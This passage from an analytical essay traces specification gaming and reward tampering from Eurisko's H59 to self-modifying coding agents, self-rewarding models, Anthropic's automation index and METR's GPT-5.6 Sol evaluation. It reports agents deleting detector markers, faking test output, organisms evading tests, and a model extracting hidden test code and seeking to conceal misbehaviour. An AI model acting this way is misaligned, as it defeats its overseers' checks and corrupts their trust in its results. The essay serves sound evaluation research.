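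| Case | What happened | Type of failure | Closest variant of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Heuristics written for sets became less useful for judging numbers | A proxy that stops tracking value, if the ratings did drift | Extremal |
| H59 | A heuristic added its name to the discoverers of valuable conjectures | An altered record of credit | Causal |
| Free-riding classifiers | A rule could share a payoff just by being active when it arrived | Credit won by position | Causal |
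| Traveller fleets | Ships carried 101 people so that the first crew hit did no harm | A loophole in a stated objective | Extremal |

AM is the weakest example of specification gaming. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after AM's first 200 discoveries. This shows that AM was producing worse concepts, but not that it rated them highly, as it would have if its ratings had drifted. Even if they had, AM only followed a measure that had become less reliable.

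H59 fits the description of reward tampering better, since it falsified the record of credit. But in the usual examples the whole system gets a high score on its designers' objective, whereas H59 was one part of a program that gained at the expense of the rest.

Free-riding classifiers also gain in ways that harm the system, but the flaw is in the formula that divides payoffs, so their behavior is closer to specification gaming than to tampering.

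Whether the Traveller fleets count as specification gaming depends on whose intentions matter. The tournament's directors were "chagrined" that such a bizarre fleet had won, but Lenat only wanted to win. By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, the fleet gamed the directors' specification but not Lenat's.

Lenat's explanation of the loopholes resembles later accounts of specification gaming. He wrote that any 100-page model of the world is bound to be incomplete. Most human players applied principles from real warfare and so arrived at the sort of fleet the game's designers expected. Eurisko had no common sense knowledge, so it had few assumptions about what a good fleet should look like.

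### Did the early cases lead to the later idea?

Calling the early failures "precursors" can mean that they were earlier instances of the same problem or that they helped later researchers recognize it. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker.

Some later researchers did know about Eurisko, including Schmidhuber, Baum and Durdanovic, who criticized how it assigned credit. Schmidhuber later designed the Gödel machine, which Ring and Orseau discussed when they introduced the delusion box. Everitt later worked on both self-modification and reward tampering. These links are the strongest evidence that research on reward hacking descended from work on Eurisko. But the criticisms of Eurisko were about credit assignment in general, not H59, and researchers who studied reward hacking had plenty of examples from their own experiments. People seem to have put Eurisko on the lists because they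 noticed the resemblance afterwards.

The resemblance is not purely hindsight, because Lenat recognized H59 as an example of a "generic type of finessing" of Eurisko's evaluation mechanism. Samuel had gone further in one respect, by fixing the piece-advantage term to stop his program from reaching consistent scores with useless features.

But Lenat gave this lesson little attention. His paper presents H59 briefly as one of two strange "bugs". It ends with eight conclusions about what automated discovery requires, such as an unexplored field and a suitable language for representing concepts. None of them is about protecting the program's measure of success.

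### Pursuing a score or being selected by it

One objection to calling H59 specification gaming is that nothing in Eurisko was trying to raise H59's Worth. Selection explains how H59 reached a Worth of 999 but not how it arose, and Lenat did not explain that either. Eurisko normally recorded a heuristic's name on the concepts that heuristic created, so a small change to where a heuristic wrote its name might have been enough to produce H59. H59 was also one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, so selection had little time to refine the trick.

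Lenat's difficulty in preventing the trick doesn't show that the program was pursuing credit either. A program that keeps varying its rules can find a way around a new safeguard by chance, without looking for one.

However, Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by behavior, and their definition does not require a goal. Many examples on the list come from evolutionary methods, in which programs vary and the highest-scoring ones survive, so GenProg could delete the answer file without having a high score as its goal.

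Selection can even produce behavior that looks like deliberate deception. In one experiment on the list, a researcher tried to limit how fast digital organisms reproduced by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and deleting it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved not to reproduce when they encountered signs of the test environment. When he randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed by chance.

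If specification gaming required the pursuit of a score, these cases and H59 would have to come off the list. It seems better to keep them and conclude less from them. H59 is evidence that a program can reward falsification when its rules can write to the record of credit, but not that a program will search for ways to falsify the record. The difference matters for safeguards, because a program that pursues a score might plan its way around a new barrier, whereas selection can get past one only if a suitable variation happens to appear.

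### How much one anecdote can support

Stories about misbehaving programs are not always reliable. Armstrong's list included a report that the computer-controlled ships in the video game *Elite Dangerous* had created super weapons. A reader traced this to a programmer's explanation of a networking bug unrelated to learning. Readers also discussed the well-known story of a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned to recognize the weather. They could not find a firm source, and in the version they traced to Minsky, the cause was differences in how the film had been developed.

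Another reader wrote that Eurisko used to shut itself down overnight after rating doing nothing as better than making a mistake, and that Lenat added protected code for this reason. The comment gives no source, and Lenat's 1983 paper describes the protected code as a response to H59.

The H59 story has better support than these. Lenat observed the heuristic himself, published the account in a scientific journal, and gave specific details, including a change he made to the program as a result. But he was the only known witness, and the story made his program sound surprisingly clever. White_Flame describes AM and Eurisko as programs with "grand claims but few eyewitnesses".

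One reliable case shows that something can happen, but not how often. Krakovna's list can't be used to estimate how often it happens either, because it leaves out the systems that did what their designers wanted. She found a long list useful because people tend to respond to a single example by suggesting how to close that loophole, and this response is less convincing when there are fifty examples.

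The claim that Eurisko was an early example of tampering depends on H59, but the general argument about specification gaming doesn't, since GenProg and many other programs provide similar evidence. Even if no copy of H59 survives, researchers could partly test the claim about Eurisko using its recovered code. They could check whether the program used the names of discoverers when it raised a heuristic's Worth, and whether a heuristic could add its own name without having contributed anything.

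## Language-model systems that judge and credit their own changes, 2023–2026

In Eurisko's early versions, a small change to a long heuristic usually ruined it. Large language models, trained on vast amounts of text and code, can write whole pages of working code, so they are a much better source of changes. Researchers have built them into *agents*, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and let it run commands and edit files. Some agents edit their own code. They usually leave the model unchanged and edit the software around it, such as its tools and instructions.

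A language-model system that edits itself still needs a way to tell whether an edit helped. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), one of the first such systems, rated a program-improving program by the quality of the programs it produced. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that doing well at a task does not always require the same skills as self-improvement. They therefore had a coding agent improve its own coding, so that a higher score on a coding test should also mean the agent can edit itself better, though they acknowledged that this was an assumption.

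### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Where the original Gödel machine requires a proof, the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, tests each change on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. It began with one simple agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeated four steps:

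1. Choose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Have another model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent failed and propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

In step 2, o1 also saw the official tests for the failed task, which the agents never saw. It was instructed to suggest improvements that would help with any software, but some information about the tests could still have reached the agents through its suggestions.

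The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

where the score is between 0 and 1. Suppose agent P scores 0.5 and has four children, while agent Q scores 0.3 and has none. P's weight is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, and Q's is 0.12 × 1, or 0.12. The system is slightly more likely to choose Q, because it has already explored several changes to P.

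The archive keeps changes that look bad at first, so they can still prove useful later. In the history of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, two edits lowered the score before later ones raised it to a new high. A program that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both edits and lost the later improvements built on them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The table shows the best scores after 80 cycles on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

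| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row matters most for the claim of self-improvement. When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. Agogino and Tumer's measure therefore assigns 11 points to the agents' growing skill at self-modification. It assigns 27 to the archive. The two credits add up to more than the whole gain because each part needed the other, as with changes that work only together.

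These comparisons are stronger for Polyglot than for SWE-bench. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap of about 10 points is probably not due to chance. Zhang and colleagues reported no repeated runs on SWE-bench, where a single run took about two weeks.

Selection probably inflated some of the scores. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to choose it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, a score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the highest-scoring of many agents was probably lucky. The gain on the full benchmark was still 16.5 points.

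Tests with other models and tasks give better evidence that the edits were useful, because the system had not selected for those results. The best agent from the SWE-bench run raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run beat the starting agent by only a little more than one point when tested with other models, scoring 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues also took these results as evidence of general improvement, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

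### Faked tests and missing markers

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output without running anything. In one case, the invented output showed six tests passing. Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind the project, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such text became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

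Sakana AI describes this as the system hacking its reward function. But a false record could not by itself raise the agent's official score, because the benchmark used its own tests. The false record gave the agent misleading evidence about its own work, which could lead it to stop checking code that still had errors.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the DGM to fix the problem. They inserted special markers in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. The agent lost points if the model's ordinary text contained these markers, because that meant the model had imitated a tool call. Each new agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitation and, if it did, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

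One agent made real progress and averaged 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but it had removed the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but they no longer set off the detector because there were no markers for the model to copy.

This is reward tampering, much like Eurisko's H59, except that H59 added a false entry to the record of credit and this agent removed the evidence that would have counted against it. The agents could not change the DGM's archive or how it chose parents, but they could change the code that wrote the markers, because that code was part of the agent.

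The edit replaced the markers with a new format for recording tool calls. This looks like ordinary tidying of the code, and selection would have favored it whatever the reason, so it does not show that the agent set out to deceive the detector. However, Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the detection code, which suggests that some edits drew on knowledge of the scoring method rather than varying blindly. The researchers caught the problem because the archive recorded every edit.

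### Credit from descendants

The DGM rates an agent by its own test results and considers its children only by counting them. Wang and colleagues argued that this could favor an agent that scores well but leads nowhere. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, credits an agent for the results of its whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is

tests passed by the agent and its descendants / all tests taken by them

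Here is a hypothetical family tree in which A and B are both edited versions of the same starting agent.

| Agent | Parent | Passed | Failed | Own score | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting agent | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| A1 | A | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A2 | A | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | Starting agent | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 23/40 = 0.58 |
| B1 | B | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 19/30 = 0.63 |
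| B2 | B1 | 13 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Agent A scores higher than agent B, but A's children got worse while B's descendants got better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives A a weight of 0.17 and B a weight of 0.13, making A more likely to be chosen for another edit, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B.

HGM chooses an agent by *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random number for each agent from a range of plausible success rates and picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide when an agent has had few tests, so a new agent can be chosen even if another has a higher estimate. With the results in the table, A would draw a higher number than B only about 2% of the time. HGM narrows the ranges as its budget runs out, so it chooses the agent with the highest estimate more often.

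HGM also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. It keeps the number of agents at roughly the number of tests so far raised to the power of 0.6, or about 55 agents after 800 tests. If every agent took the same 60 tasks, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents. HGM runs more of its tests on agents that have done well, which moves each clade's estimate toward its best members.

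Like the success-story algorithm, HGM credits an early change for what later changes achieve, and it does not divide the credit. B2's 13 passes count in full for B2, B1 and B. If B's edit was harmful and B1 repaired the damage, B still gets credit for the success that followed. HGM might then choose B again and create another agent with the same fault. But the final version does not have to include the faulty edit, because the archive contains alternatives.

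Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew the true value of each clade, meaning the expected performance of the final agent chosen from that clade. The assumptions include that proofs use no resources, that tests can be repeated, and that only the final agent's performance counts. HGM estimates the true value by averaging results so far, so the theorem explains the designers' aim but does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

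The HGM paper checked the estimate by measuring how well it predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. HGM's estimate left out the branch containing the best descendant, so that the score being predicted wasn't also used to make the prediction. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Weighted figures give more importance to predictions based on more tests. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, is another 2025 system that edits its own code.

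| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score predicted its descendants' performance fairly weakly, which supports looking further ahead. HGM's advantage was much smaller on SWE-bench when every prediction counted equally. Each system also produced its own family tree, so the correlations come from different sets of agents.

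Each system then had 800 tests to find the best agent it could. They all started from the same agent, which scored 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Processor hours, SWE-bench | Processor hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | Repeated errors | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

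HGM's agent solved two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the DGM's, far too few to establish that it was better. The savings in processor time are larger, but they come partly from running many tests and edits at once rather than from better credit assignment. Wang and colleagues did not test a version of HGM that kept the new scheduling but rated agents only by their own scores, so the comparison can't show how much time each change saved.

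A longer run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 non-overlapping tasks from a related benchmark, the final agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent using the same model. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is a single task, so the result is fairly described as "human-level" but not "better than human".

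### Successors in 2026

The DGM can change an agent but not the hand-written procedure that generates instructions for changing it. *Hyperagents* (2026) also makes that procedure editable and extends the DGM beyond coding. The system no longer depends on better coding making an agent better at improving itself. But an improvement to the procedure may not raise the agent's score immediately, so judging it requires looking at the agent's descendants, as HGM does.

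According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Dream-RSI improves its exploration policies by replaying records of earlier discoveries, and leaves the coding agent itself unchanged. Replays should use fewer resources than new experiments, but old records may provide little evidence about edits that nobody tried. COMPOSER had the same limitation when evaluating rules that would send a planner down an unexplored path.

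*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) proposes rating code edits internally before running them. AIDE², a system it cites, instead keeps a rewrite of itself only if it passes a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for the program to fit its edits to the test. But if the program repeatedly learns which edits passed, it still gains some information about the test, and selection can still favor edits that passed by luck.

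Successive systems have scored higher, but they also used better models, so the rise in scores does not measure progress in self-modification. The DGM reached 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HGM reached 56.7% with GPT-5 mini, and a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues reported 78.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Changing the model can make a large difference on its own. Before any self-modification, Zhang and colleagues' starting agent scored 20% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a closely related agent scored 40% on a similar set of tasks with GPT-5 mini.

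### Models trained on their own verdicts

Other systems change the model itself and use its own judgments as the reward. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., January 2024) describes an early example. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. The newly trained model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

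Over two rounds, the share of comparisons in which the model beat GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. A separate model judged these comparisons, so the trained model could not raise the figure just by giving itself higher scores. But the outside judge was only a proxy for what people want. The answers grew much longer during training, and such judges tend to favor long answers. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a preference for length shared by the trained model and the outside judge.

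On mathematics problems, the training program can judge answers more simply, without being given the right one. The model answers the same question many times, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. Each attempt that reaches that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

Suppose a model answers two questions many times. On the first, 60% of its answers are correct. On the second, 30% are correct and 45% give the same wrong answer. If training makes the model always give the most common answer, the results are:

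| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Agreement with the majority before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Second | 30% | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| Average | 45% | 50% | 52.5% | 100% |

Average accuracy rises, but the model can no longer answer the second question correctly. The reward rises on both questions, so it does not distinguish the improvement from the loss. If the most common answer were wrong for most questions, the same training would reduce average accuracy.

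In *TTRL*, a paper from April 2025, Zuo and colleagues tested majority-vote rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on problems from a 2024 American competition without giving it the answers. Its accuracy on those problems rose from about 13% to about 40%. The trained model also did better than a majority vote of the original model's answers. That can happen because the vote changes as the model learns, and because learning on one question can help with another.

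The training did not use the true answers, so the improvement on those problems was real. It is less clear that the votes caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues trained the same model with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
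| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost four-fifths of the gain that majority-vote rewards did. The researchers found that training made the model more likely to reason by writing computer code, which it already did well. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The test results correctly showed that the model had improved, but without the random-reward control, it would have been easy to credit the improvement to the wrong cause.

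Later in 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?* reported evidence that the Qwen model had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards steadily improved the model's performance, but random or incorrect rewards did not. An experiment on self-judgment therefore needs unfamiliar problems, more than one family of models, and a control with uninformative rewards.

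Continued training on the model's own verdicts can also destroy an early gain. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (May 2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that training a model on its own majority-vote answers at first improved accuracy about as much as training on correct answers. In longer runs, accuracy could suddenly collapse because the model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which kept its agreement with itself high.

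If a model is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, it can earn a perfect reward by answering 1 to every question. Samuel's checkers program had a similar problem, because its evaluation function could be consistent and still useless.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers.
- Take the majority answers from an earlier version of the model and keep them fixed during training.
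- Begin with easier problems, where the majority is more likely to be right.

The first brings back a small grounded performance signal, and it is the only one of the three that can reveal when a confident majority is wrong. Fixed answers keep the target from shifting toward the model's current outputs, but they preserve the earlier version's mistakes. Easier problems delay the trouble without removing its cause.

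### Who led the work at Anthropic

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, so they face the same questions on a larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure based on such evidence, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

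Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the index, which the research organization Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

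Anthropic's own models played a large part in producing these figures. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

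Using a second model guards against some mistakes, but two versions of Claude may share the same bias. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is especially important because most of the work was close to it. If the true figures were 20% at AL4 and 70% at AL3, and the judge rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the index would show 27% at AL4.

A constant bias of that size would not easily explain the rise since February. If the judge had made the same error in February, it could have rated less than 1% of the work at AL4 only if less than 10% was at AL3, and the rise in AL3 work would then itself have been very large. The trend is therefore more convincing than the exact figure of 26%, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. Having people rate a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's verdicts would give better evidence for both the trend and the figure.

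Even perfect ratings would not show how much of Anthropic's progress was due to Claude, because they record who did the work, not what would have happened without one of the contributors. A task that Claude led might have contributed little, while a researcher's quick decision might have determined whether a month's work was useful. Lenat's division of the credit for Eurisko's tournament victory had the same weakness.

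In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of employees about model use. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticized the number of responses and the wording and detail of the questions, and noted that people struggle to estimate accurately in such surveys.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that outsiders depend almost entirely on incomplete information that companies choose to release. Anthropic has said it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they would have access to systems and data comparable to that of employees. They could compare the ratings with the original records, which readers of the published index can't do.

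### How long a task could GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Outside evaluation is not conclusive if the model can interfere with the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

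METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In some cases, the model's preliminary submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
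|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model behaved the same way in each case. To see why, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the researchers leave out the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are then beyond its 50% time horizon, exactly at it, or well within it, respectively.

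METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring how often a model does what people ask, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it may not have known how to solve. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

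METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is close to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR instead relied on scores that OpenAI supplied for other benchmarks, and on the general trend in AI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research and development.

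That judgment is plausible, but it depends partly on evidence from OpenAI, the model's developer, which also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions, but it advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this problem is especially serious for agents because they can run code, which gives them many unintended ways to solve a task. Removing known faults from the tests would help with the next measurement, but a lower rate of detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It already had some reason for concern, since OpenAI had reported attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another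 copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior.
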